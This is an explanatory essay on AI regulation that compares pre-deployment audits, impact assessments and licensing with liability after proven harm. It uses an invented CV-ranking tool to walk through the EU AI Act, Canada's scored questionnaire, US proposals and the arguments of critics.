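# AI audits and impact assessments before deployment compared with liability after proven harm

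## What audits, impact assessments and liability are

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help to decide who gets a job interview or a loan, and some of those decisions are bad. Governments can respond with *ex ante* rules, which impose duties before any harm has occurred, such as testing or documenting a system before release. They can also use *ex post* remedies, which are legal consequences that follow a harm or a violation, such as damages, a fine or a court order. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, gives medicines as an example of the ex post kind, since drug companies are liable for harm that their products cause after they go on sale. Drug companies also need a regulator's approval before they can sell a medicine, so medicine has both kinds. For most AI systems, governments are still deciding how much of each they want.

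An invented case makes the choices easier to see. A vendor sells software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and an employer uses the ranking to pick people for interview. One thousand people apply from one demographic group, and the tool recommends 300 of them, or 30%. One thousand apply from another group, and it recommends 240, or 24%. The vendor is the *developer*, who builds or supplies the system, and the employer is the *deployer*, who uses it on people. (EU law calls the developer the *provider*.)

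The two percentages alone can't show whether the tool is discriminatory. The tool may have learned from years of biased hiring, or the group with the lower rate may have had less of the experience that this job needs. *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, an essay against such assessments, makes the fair point that a gap in an algorithm's decisions means little unless it is compared with the gap in human decisions. If the employer's recruiters used to pick 30% of one group and 18% of the other, the tool is an improvement.

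### Audits and impact assessments

An *AI audit* is an examination of an AI system, or of its developer's practices, against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that others can rely on. An *algorithmic impact assessment*, usually written by the developer or the deployer, is a structured account of whom a system may affect, how it may harm them and what the company will do about it. An auditor checks whether the system meets a given standard, while someone writing an impact assessment has less to start from and has to work out what could go wrong.

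The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* found no settled understanding of "algorithmic audit". Legislators who use the term may mean a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous, independent review by people with access to the data.

*Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, distinguishes two kinds of audit and two kinds of impact assessment to clarify the terms. A *bias audit* tests one narrow hypothesis. Researchers or journalists feed inputs to a system already in use and examine the outputs, generally without seeing the code. In one such audit, Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru ran labelled photographs through face-classification services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and found that the services misclassified darker-skinned women most often. In a *regulatory inspection*, an inspector checks whether a whole system, including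 the organisation around it, complies with the law. This requires either legal powers or the developer's cooperation.

Impact assessments can take place before or after a system is deployed. The creator or buyer of a system writes an *algorithmic risk assessment* before putting it into use. Researchers carry out an *algorithmic impact evaluation* afterwards to measure its effects on a population, as a Stanford team did for a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Both kinds of audit in this scheme also take place after deployment. Legislators who demand an audit before release are therefore asking for something newer, which an outsider can't do without the developer's help because there is no public product to test.

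The core of a bias audit of the CV tool is a simple calculation, the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Here it is 24/30, or 0.8. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains that New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which covers hiring software, requires disclosure of these ratios by race, sex and combinations of the two. Under that framework, the auditor also checks where the applicant data came from, whether the difference is statistically significant and whether the company has made someone responsible for the risk. An impact assessment of the same tool would be broader and might cover people whose CVs have gaps after an illness, or what the employer's staff do when they disagree with the ranking.

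It matters who carries out an audit or impact assessment and who sees the results. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes internal audits, which a company's own team runs to improve a product and check compliance, from external audits by independent third parties. Outsiders give internal audits little credit, partly because companies rarely share the results. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) separates two requirements that the EU's Digital Services Act places on the largest online platforms: an in-house risk assessment under Article 34 and an external compliance audit under Article 37. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) contrasts Canada's impact assessment, a self-assessment tool, with proposals that would require companies to submit their assessment, or a summary of it, to a government agency.

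The most ambitious proposals cover whole companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with deep access to non-public information examine the developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose systems. These auditors would review information security, models used only inside the company and how managers make safety decisions, and would report their confidence on a four-level scale.

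### Three strengths of ex ante rule

Ex ante rules vary widely in how much they restrain a developer. An *approval gate* forbids release until the system has passed a check. If the CV tool needed a licence, the vendor couldn't sell it until the licensing body accepted the 0.8 or the explanation for it. The EU AI Act's *conformity assessment* is also a gate. Before selling a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, the provider must show that it meets the legal requirements, though an outside body does the checking only in some cases.

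A *duty to assess* requires the developer or deployer to carry out the check but lets them decide whether to release the system. In Canada, officials responsible for automated decision systems must complete an online questionnaire that covers, among other things, the stakes of the decisions and the vulnerability of the people affected. The answers set a risk level, which can bring further requirements. A bare duty to assess has no such requirements, so the CV vendor could record 30% and 24%, comment on the gap and start selling immediately.

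A *periodic audit* applies to a system already in use. An auditor recalculates the rates at regular intervals, for example once a year, and the employer publishes them.

Of these measures, only a requirement to get approval before launch is a prohibition. A company that must write an impact assessment can launch once it has written it, and an audit that takes place after launch doesn't delay the launch. Critics often describe all of these measures as prohibitions, however. Chilson and Thierer (2022), in *The Coming Onslaught of "Algorithmic Fairness" Regulations*, call certification a "permission slip" approach, which is accurate enough, but they also apply "guilty until proven innocent" to a California bill that required an impact assessment before a company offered a new online service that children were likely to use. They list a bill requiring audits of recommendation algorithms as part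 of the same threat. The notes to an *event video on algorithmic auditing and ai impact assessments* (2022) also warn that auditing mandates would slow AI development significantly.

The critics have a stronger case when a bill combines two kinds of rule. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) separates *mandates*, which prescribe conduct, from *evaluation obligations*, which require a firm to identify risks or document its reasoning without dictating what it must then do. The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which never became law, paired impact assessments with a duty to eliminate or mitigate likely material harm to consumers, which no firm could satisfy by filing a document. Paperwork can also cost enough to keep a small company out of a market, but that objection is to the rule's cost, and cheaper paperwork would answer it.

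### Remedies after harm

In a private lawsuit, an injured person asks a court to make the developer or deployer pay *damages*. When a company breaks a rule, a regulator can seek a penalty, typically a fine, and often needn't show that any particular person was harmed. A court can also order a company to stop using a tool or to change it. Chilson and Thierer, who prefer this route, list what US law already offers: torts (civil claims for wrongful injury), class actions, contract law, regulators' recall powers, consumer protection rules and several layers of anti-discrimination law.

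The standard of liability partly determines what an injured person has to show. Under *negligence*, the defendant pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, it pays whether or not it was careless, which makes the firm in effect an insurer against harm, as Gillis and colleagues observe. Either standard can change behaviour long before a trial, because a vendor that expects to pay for discriminatory rankings has a reason to test for them even if no statute requires it.

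### Who has to prove what

The *burden of proof* determines which side must establish a fact, and so which side loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose nobody can tell whether the CV tool's six-point gap reflects bias or real differences between applicants. At an approval gate, the vendor has to satisfy the regulator and can't, so the tool stays off the market. If the tool was fair, the vendor has lost sales and employers have lost a useful product. In a lawsuit, the rejected applicant has to satisfy the court and can't, so she gets no compensation. If the tool was biased, she bears the loss and the vendor goes on selling it.

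An ex ante rule that requires only an assessment doesn't make the vendor prove that its tool is fair. The vendor must show only that it did the assessment. If the result is inconclusive, the vendor may release the tool anyway, and the applicant bears much the same risk as she would with no rule. A periodic audit leaves her in the same position unless the law attaches some consequence to a bad or unclear result. *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments* objects that such policies put the burden of proof on businesses. It quotes the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document under which deployers should "demonstrate that the system protects against algorithmic discrimination". That wording does put the burden on businesses, because it calls for more than an assessment.

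The burden of proof in a lawsuit doesn't always fall entirely on the claimant. Under the US doctrine of *disparate impact*, unequal selection rates can open a case, and the main question is then whether the employer can show a business justification for the tool. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still show that the system caused the harm. A regulator that seeks a fine normally has to prove the violation too, but it can often compel the release of documents that a rejected applicant has never seen.

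### When a rule applies and when somebody checks

Gillis and colleagues show that lawmakers deciding between "before harm" and "after harm" face two choices. Lawmakers choose which stage of a system's life a rule governs (*rule timing*) and when anybody checks compliance with it (*scrutiny timing*). Each can fall before training, meaning before the developer fits the model to data; after training but before deployment; or after deployment. They call these stages ex-ante, ex-interim and ex-post, so their "ex-ante" is narrower than the usual sense, which covers everything before harm.

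Nobody can check a rule before the thing it governs exists, so three of the nine combinations drop out. For the CV tool, the other six might look like this:

| What the rule governs | Check before training | Check before deployment | Check after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: no applicants' names | A licensing body reviews the vendor's data plan | An assessor confirms from the documentation that the vendor removed the names | An investigator searches the training data after a complaint |
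| Finished model: the ranking must predict job performance | Impossible | A regulator reviews the vendor's test results before sale | A court asks, once a gap has appeared, whether the ranking predicted performance |
| Results: recommendation rates must not diverge too far | Impossible | Impossible | An auditor compares 30% with 24% |

Gillis and colleagues care most about the middle row. An employer can't fully inspect a human recruiter's judgement before she starts work, but it can run a finished model on test cases before anyone applies. A rule about the model also targets what the vendor controls. Results depend partly on who happens to apply, so a rule about results alone can punish a vendor for bad luck.

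A rule of this kind need not involve a check before release. Discrimination law often works the other way round: unequal results trigger the case, and the court then looks back at how and why the employer chose its screening method. The attraction is cost. Inspecting a model usually costs more than looking at its results, so a regulator can watch the results and pay for an inspection only when they look bad. If *c*<sub>post</sub> is the cost of checking results, *c*<sub>interim</sub> the cost of inspecting the model and δ the probability that bad results trigger an inspection, the regulator expects to spend

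*c*<sub>post</sub> + δ × *c*<sub>interim</sub>

instead of paying *c*<sub>interim</sub> every time. In the authors' worked example, a lender choosing between risky and cautious credit models, checking results is free and the regulator's inspection bill falls to a quarter. The catch is that by the time anyone looks, real people have already gone through the system. Gillis and colleagues concede that this is a problem where harm is spreading and somebody needs to stop it at once.

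### The CV tool under each approach

At an approval gate, the vendor submits its test results and waits, the employer keeps hiring as before, and the applicant encounters the tool only if it passes. Under a duty to assess, the vendor records the gap, may adjust the tool, and releases it. The employer may also have to do an assessment, and the applicant probably never learns that either document exists. With a periodic audit, the 0.8 ratio becomes public after months of use. The vendor then has to explain it, and the employer has to decide whether to keep the tool. The applicant can read the ratio but can't tell whether it had anything to do with her. Under liability alone, the vendor sells the tool on the first day, the employer starts ranking people with it, and nothing further happens until a rejected applicant suspects the software and finds a lawyer. If the whole gap is bias, the tool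 should have recommended 60 of the 760 people it passed over in her group, but she can't know whether she is one of them.

*Mobley v. Workday* is an ongoing liability case in which job applicants are suing Workday, an HR software company, over tools that score and rank candidates. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported in June that bias claims against the company would go ahead. According to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, the court has let the applicants sue Workday as an agent of the employers, but only over what Workday's own AI does, not over criteria an employer chose. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belongs to the employers. Nobody has yet proved discrimination, and the court will hear the applicants'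 bid for a full class action on 9 March 2027.

Colorado has chosen duties that apply without an approval or proven harm. The state repealed and replaced its 2024 AI Act on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, an employer whose software materially influences a hiring decision must give notice that it uses such a tool (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). After a rejection, it must also describe the tool's role in plain language, and the applicant can ask how to correct inaccurate personal data. An applicant who sues must still prove her case, but she will know that software played a part in the decision.

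## The case for checking AI systems before they are used

Under Colorado's new law, job applicants will find out only after they are rejected that software contributed to the decision. Supporters of ex ante rules want the vendor to show that its software ranks applicants fairly, or at least to investigate whether it does, before any employer uses it.

Supporters of checks before deployment disagree about how much the vendor should have to show. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes making high-risk AI unlawful until its developer has justified it. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) makes a similar proposal for the United States, where a federal agency would approve the most dangerous algorithms before sale, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018)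 proposes a milder scheme, in which public bodies would publish an assessment of a system and hear objections before they buy it.

### Why a remedy may come too late

Some harms cannot be repaired. Tutt gives the example of algorithms that run a power grid or assist in surgery, where a single failure can kill. Malgieri and Pasquale add cases in which even stopping the harm hurts people. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companionship chatbot, and then ChatGPT, which distressed some users who depended on them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but by then it could only choose between tolerating unlawful systems and hurting the people who relied on them. The authority's complaints included a lack of age checks, which an inspector could have noticed before either product was released. This argument is weaker for the CV tool than for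 a surgical robot, because a lost job interview is less final than a death and money can partly make up for it.

People may also never find out that a system has harmed them. Malgieri and Pasquale describe research on users of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, who had searched heavily for information about Parkinson's disease. Machine learning detected small tremors in their mouse movements that no human observer could have seen. A doctor could use such a signal for early diagnosis, but an employer could also use it to avoid hiring people who might fall ill, and those people would have no reason to suspect anything or to sue. A licensing body could allow the medical use and forbid the use in hiring. Europeans already have a right to ask companies what data they hold about them, but few people have time to ask every company that might have inferred something about them.

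Even a person who suspects the software is at fault will struggle to show what went wrong. In Tutt's example, a hiring algorithm favours one group. The cause could be a programmer's typing error, skewed training data, discrimination in society that the data reflect, or chance, and finding it could be nearly impossible. The developer is best placed to investigate because it has the data and the model.

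Advocates of approval rules think the rules also create knowledge that wouldn't otherwise exist. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. In Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*, Connor Dunlop, a policy researcher who has worked on EU regulation, makes the related point that approval before sale gives regulators a natural moment to get information from developers. This may be the best argument for acting early, because a court can order a company to hand over test results only if the company ran the tests.

 

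Another weakness of fines is that companies can plan for them. The AI Now Institute argues that rich technology firms treat fines as an item in the annual budget. Suppose a vendor expects to earn €10 million from a doubtful tool and sees a 10% chance of a €20 million fine. The expected fine is €2 million, so the vendor sells the tool. If the vendor needed approval first, it would earn nothing until the tool passed. Larger or more likely fines would also change this calculation, so the example is more an argument against weak enforcement than against fines themselves.

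### Licences and an "FDA for algorithms"

Malgieri and Pasquale's scheme would grant a developer a licence only if it showed that its system met requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. They call this *justification*, which means offering proof that a result complies with a norm, and distinguish it from explanation, which describes how the system reached the result. The CV vendor could explain that its tool marks people down for gaps in employment and still fail to justify doing so.

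Malgieri and Pasquale take most of their norms from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), including fairness and the rule that a company may use only the data it needs. An employer doesn't need to know an applicant's religion or whether she might take maternity leave to choose the best candidate, so a tool that used either would break that rule. The developer would publish its justification, or a summary, which people could use to contest decisions. Regulators could start with the largest companies, such as those whose systems affect more than a million people, and use licence fees to pay for the work. Malgieri and Pasquale also want audits and licence renewals, since a company can abandon its promises after it gets a licence.

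Tutt's agency would have a wider range of powers and would require approval, the strongest of them, less often. It would sort algorithms by how predictable, explainable and dangerous they are, and leave most of them alone. It might require disclosure for some. Only certain algorithms in certain uses would need approval, and the agency could attach conditions, such as allowing a self-driving system only on motorways.

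He also sketches possible tests, such as requiring software that screens job applicants to show, with 95% confidence, that it doesn't underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%. The 20% figure comes from US employment guidelines, which generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The CV tool's ratio of 0.8 just meets the guideline but fails Tutt's test. With only 1,000 applicants in each group, chance can shift the ratio a good deal, and by the usual approximation the vendor can be 95% confident only that the true ratio is above about 0.71. For the vendor to be 95% confident of a ratio above 0.8, the tool would have needed to recommend about 270 people from the second group instead of 240.

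For self-driving cars, Tutt suggests requiring fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, again with 95% confidence. A car that had no fatal accidents would have to drive about 265 million miles to show that it met this standard. A developer probably couldn't do that without, in effect, releasing the car. Conditional approval helps, because evidence from motorways can accumulate before the car is allowed on other roads, but it still makes the public part of the test.

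Tutt relies heavily on the FDA's history. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, without testing the mixture for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children, and the next year Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale. In the early 1960s the agency held up thalidomide, a sedative, for a year because the evidence looked poor, and during that year it became clear that the drug caused severe birth defects. Tutt expects algorithms to produce the same cycle of disaster and reform, and would prefer to make the reforms before the disasters happen.

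The thalidomide case is good evidence that a delay can save people when the regulator has reason to doubt a company's claims. The lesson applies less clearly to software. A pill has the same chemical composition wherever a doctor prescribes it, whereas the CV tool's results depend on who applies and what the employer does with the ranking. The AI Now Institute is interested in the FDA model but warns that a similar agency for AI could slip into "check-box certification" and give companies a chance to capture their regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) nonetheless applies the FDA approach to foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build many other products.

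### Review before a public body buys

Reisman and colleagues begin their argument with the US National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to assess how a proposed action would affect the environment and publish the result. They concede that the process hasn't stopped environmental damage, but say it has informed the public and made officials take the environment more seriously.

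Under their version for algorithms, a city council that wanted to buy the CV tool would first publish its definition of an automated decision system, so that it couldn't quietly leave the tool out. It would then disclose what the tool was for, assess how it might affect different groups, and say how outside researchers could examine it once it was in use. The public would comment, and anyone who thought the assessment inadequate could complain to an oversight body or go to court. The council would repeat the process regularly, perhaps every two years.

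Reisman and colleagues want every system assessed before an agency uses it, however the agency acquires it. Their reason is a case in New Orleans, where Palantir, a data analysis company, gave its software to the police free of charge. This made the software less visible to the city council than a purchase would have. After journalists revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract lapse.

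The timing also gives the agency some bargaining power. Before it signs a contract, it can insist that the vendor waive trade secrecy over tests for accuracy and bias, and decline the contract if the vendor refuses. But the agency has this power because it is a customer, and the proposal covers only public agencies. A law that made private companies assess themselves would create no similar bargaining power. Selbst points out in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that an assessment depends on expertise and information that only a project's creators have, so companies will always have some discretion over what goes into it.

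### Weak and strong precaution

These proposals rest on two versions of the *precautionary principle*. Under the weak version, uncertainty about a harm doesn't excuse inaction. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, applies this version to serious or irreversible damage. The strong version forbids an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. If nobody can tell why the CV tool favours one group, a government following the weak version can still demand more tests or a public notice, while one following the strong version must keep the tool off the market.

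Reisman and colleagues' scheme relies only on the weak principle. A public body must investigate and listen, and a challenger can try to stop the purchase, but nobody has to prove the system safe. Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal relies on the strong principle because it would presume high-risk AI to be unlawful. Tutt's proposal relies on the strong principle for the few algorithms that would require approval, and on the weak one for those that would be subject only to disclosure requirements.

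The reasons for acting early support the weak principle fairly easily. An advocate of the strong one must also believe that keeping a good system off the market does less damage than releasing a bad one. That is plausible for software that guesses which job applicants have Parkinson's disease, since society loses little by going without it. It is doubtful for the CV tool if human recruiters used to treat the second group worse than the tool does, because blocking the tool would then hurt the people the regulator meant to protect. Cass Sunstein, a US legal scholar, has attacked the strong principle, arguing that inaction carries risks too.

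### The CV tool under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the most detailed attempt to put such ideas into law. The vendor must first work out whether its tool is *high-risk*, the Act's term for systems that carry heavier duties because of their use. The term covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, and AI for a list of sensitive uses, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A system with a listed use is exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. The CV tool profiles people, so it is high-risk.

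Risk management requires the vendor to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The vendor must also check the training data for bias and, before selling the tool, test it against measures the vendor chose in advance. In practice, the vendor would have to find the gap between 30% and 24% and decide what to do about it. The Act sets no minimum ratio, so the vendor has to pick a threshold and be ready to defend it.

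The vendor records all this in *technical documentation*, which also covers the tool's design, data and human oversight. It must keep the file for ten years and show it to regulators on request. The public can't read it. Malgieri and Pasquale criticised the draft Act for this, because a rejected applicant can't use a confidential file to challenge a decision. A public database will hold only basic details of most listed systems.

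The conformity assessment comes next and takes one of two forms. In a third-party assessment, a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work, examines the system. In an internal assessment, the provider checks its own documentation and quality controls against the Act. Most high-risk systems are assessed internally, including the CV vendor's and almost all others on the list of sensitive uses. The exception on that list is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, which need a notified body if the provider hasn't fully applied the official technical standards. Products such as medical devices follow their own safety laws, which often require an outside body.

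Once the vendor is satisfied that the tool complies, it signs a declaration saying so, registers the tool and adds the CE mark. It can then start selling the tool without official approval, and possibly without any official having looked at it.

Some deployers must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do and how they would respond to that harm, and then notify the national regulator of the results. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that uses an AI tool to rank CVs would have to do the assessment, but a supermarket using the same tool wouldn't, although it must assign a competent person to oversee the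 tool and tell applicants that it is using one.

After the sale, the vendor must still collect data on how the tool performs and report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days of learning about them. If it changes the tool substantially, it must repeat the conformity assessment. National authorities can demand corrections, order the tool off the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

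None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. When the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards weren't ready and that many member states had been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules. The standards matter because they turn phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into requirements that engineers can test. A government can't sensibly make companies prove that they meet an unfinished standard. Until the new dates, a European applicant has to rely on older laws, such as the GDPR and the rules against discrimination.

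### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada has a simpler scheme for its federal departments. Officials complete an online questionnaire before they launch a system that makes or supports decisions about people. Some questions add points for risk, such as how long a decision's effects last. Others give credit for precautions, such as consulting experts or testing the data for bias. A department that earns at least 80% of the available credit gets a 15% reduction in the system's risk score. The system is then assigned to one of four levels, based on its final score as a percentage of the maximum.

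| Level | Score | Likely effect of the decisions | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, and brief | None | The system may make it | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate and short-term | At least one expert | The system may make it | None |
| III | 51–75% | High and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person must make it | The department's most senior official |
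| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | At least two experts | A person must make it | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Canada requires an assessment for every system, but requires approval only for the riskiest. Departments must publish the results, which partly meets what Reisman and colleagues wanted, although the public has no formal right to comment before launch.

The scoring awkwardly allows precautions to remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. Suppose a system for sorting benefit claims has a risk score of 58%, which puts it on level III. With enough credit for precautions, the score falls by 15% to 49.3%, which is level II, where that requirement no longer applies. The precautions may well make mistakes rarer, but a claimant who loses her income because of one is harmed just as much. Officials in the department that wants the system also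 fill in the answers that determine its score.

### Whether companies can assess themselves

Critics who want stronger rules focus much of their criticism on self-assessment. In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, Wachter (2024) argues that the AI Act relies too much on companies certifying themselves, which she blames on lobbying by technology companies and member states. She wants third-party conformity assessments and external audits instead.

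Edwards (2022), in *Regulating AI in Europe*, found problems in the first draft of the EU AI Act that an outside assessor wouldn't entirely solve. She argued that the draft treated AI like a dishwasher, as though the manufacturer could make it safe once and for all. But buyers adapt AI systems, and the systems change as they process new data. One company may also build on another's model without being able to inspect it. An employer could take a CV tool that passed every test and set it to reject anyone below the top 5%, and the vendor would never have measured the results. Edwards also objected that the draft gave the people affected almost no role, with no say before certification and no right to complain afterwards.

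Legislators addressed some of these points in the final Act, which lets people complain to a regulator and, in many cases, ask for an explanation of a decision. It also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. But the Act added an exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks, under which providers of listed systems must judge their own systems' risk. The Commission had defended its fixed list of high-risk uses partly because providers wouldn't have to make that judgement, and Edwards agreed that they might game it or be too optimistic.

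Defenders of self-assessment can reply that outside checks cost money and take time, as Edwards acknowledges, and that there may not be enough qualified assessors. They can add that self-assessment involves more than trust, because the vendor signs a declaration and keeps a file, and an inspector who later finds that the file was false has an easy case. Gillis and colleagues argue for inspecting only when results look bad, which supports this approach because regulators can save their effort for suspicious systems.

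The reply works only if regulators carry out inspections. Malgieri and Pasquale wanted licences largely because regulators lack the money and staff to catch offenders afterwards, and self-assessment depends on those same regulators. Without inspections, a dishonest vendor that just copies out the paperwork gets the same CE mark as an honest one that does the work. Self-assessment still has some value because it makes companies create records, but it is a poor substitute for the approval that Tutt or Malgieri and Pasquale had in mind.

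### What a measure of risk leaves out

Kaminski raises a more basic objection in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. She sees lawmakers in Europe and the United States converging on *risk regulation*, in which companies estimate the harm a technology may do and try to reduce it. This approach works best for harms that people can count. It works poorly for harms to dignity or individual rights, and it can make a political choice look technical. It also tends to rest on the assumption that companies will use the technology once they have fixed it, when sometimes they shouldn't use it at all.

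The CV tool shows what she means. Somebody has to decide how far below 1 its impact ratio may fall. An engineer can calculate the 0.8 but has no special authority to declare it fair. Because the ratio compares groups, it also can't show whether the tool treated any particular applicant properly.

Supporters of ex ante rules can answer part of this criticism. A law can ban a use outright, as the EU AI Act does for some systems, including most software that infers workers' emotions. The justification that Malgieri and Pasquale propose covers whether a use is legitimate as well as whether it is accurate, so a licensing body could refuse a tool that worked perfectly. Kaminski herself counts the environmental model of democratic oversight, which Reisman and colleagues borrowed, as one of several kinds of risk regulation. Public comment lets people raise harms that are hard to quantify, although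 a public body can listen to them and still buy the system.

Her point about compensation is harder to answer, because risk regulation usually doesn't compensate injured people. It also lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide by revealing unexpected harms. Malgieri and Pasquale accept that licences should complement lawsuits and later enforcement, not replace them. Suppose the vendor improves its tool until the ratio reaches 0.95 and a regulator approves it. The tool may still rank an applicant lower because she spent a year off work with cancer. Her case barely changes the average, and if she wants the employer or the vendor to pay for what she lost, she will have to bring her own claim.

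## The case for acting only after proven harm

Some writers think governments should control AI mainly through individual claims like hers and action by regulators. The best known is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) calls his approach *permissionless innovation*. Governments would generally let developers release what they like and treat new AI products as "innocent until proven guilty". The CV vendor could start selling its tool at once, and a court or regulator would intervene only after somebody showed that the tool broke the law.

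Under this approach, governments would do more than respond to proven harm. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock write that Thierer's scheme has governments enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through *soft law*, meaning standards and codes that companies follow by choice. Thierer also accepts that some advance rules may become necessary. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) want liability to be the main control on AI, but they accept that society may ban some systems outright.

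### Recent statements of the position

In testimony to Congress in May 2025, Thierer asked whether AI would be "born free", as he thinks the internet was, or "born inside a regulatory cage". US legislators, mostly in the states, had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in under five months. He wanted Congress to suspend state AI rules for a "learning period" while still letting states pass laws that applied to all technologies alike. The House of Representatives approved a ten-year suspension, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (November 2026), he predicted that the states would keep adding rules and that smaller companies would suffer most.

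Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the public should want something before officials do it. Ball nevertheless takes the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons seriously and expects some form of superintelligence within 20 years.

Ball's recent complaint is about the federal government. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models. According to the Hoover Institution, the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball argued that it had created a licensing system anyway, since the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and had apparently asked OpenAI to restrict GPT 5.6. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026)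 still described a "de facto" licensing system, under a framework that the administration hadn't published. Supporters of permissionless innovation and of licensing both have reason to dislike this, because developers can't prepare for a test without knowing its criteria and the public can't tell what the test establishes.

### Reasons to wait

Thierer and his allies doubt that officials can foresee how people will use a new technology. As an example of failed forecasting, Winter and Bullock cite solar power, which kept growing by about 25% a year for more than a decade while forecasters expected its growth to level off or fall. Kretschmer and colleagues add that users and other companies keep finding uses for digital products that their makers never planned. This is a good argument against trying to list every danger of a general-purpose model, but it applies poorly to the CV tool, because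 anybody could have predicted that hiring software might discriminate.

Waiting also lets governments learn from real harms instead of guessing. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group, wants regulators to act only on demonstrated market failures, and uses the term *option value of information* for what a government gains by keeping its choices open. Suppose some type of software is equally likely to be harmless or to do €40 million of harm, and a licensing rule would prevent all the harm but cost society €10 million. Licensing now is worth €10 million on average, which is half of €40 million minus the cost. If the government waits a year, it can license the software only if it proves harmful, but by then the software will have done some harm, *h*. In millions of euros, waiting is worth

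½ × (40 − *h* − 10)

which is more than 10 only if *h* is less than 10. With €4 million of harm in the first year, waiting is worth €13 million and is the better choice. With €20 million, it is worth €5 million and is the worse one. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices the harm within the year, which is doubtful when rejected applicants don't know that software ranked them.

Supporters of this approach argue that existing law already covers most of what people fear from AI. In his testimony, Thierer points to much the same remedies as in his earlier work with Chilson, and cites a 2023 statement by the heads of four federal agencies that their powers extended to automated systems. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) is also sceptical of constant calls to "future proof" the law against AI.

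Finally, delay also causes harm. If the employer's recruiters used to pick 18% of the second group and the tool picks 24%, then for every 1,000 people in that group who apply while a regulator deliberates, 60 fewer will be recommended than if the tool were in use. Delaying a medical tool could lead to deaths. Developers also lose money. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball points out that a frontier model has only a few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay shortens the time a lab has to recover its costs.

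### Thierer's objections to mandatory audits

Thierer makes his most detailed case against compulsory audits and impact assessments in the R Street Institute's *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He starts with the US National Environmental Policy Act, which Reisman and colleagues took as a model for assessing algorithms. Early environmental impact statements were short, some under ten pages. They now average more than 600 pages and four and a half years to complete, and a few have taken 17 years or more. Thierer expects AI assessments to grow in the same way, and each stage to give opponents of a project another chance to block it.

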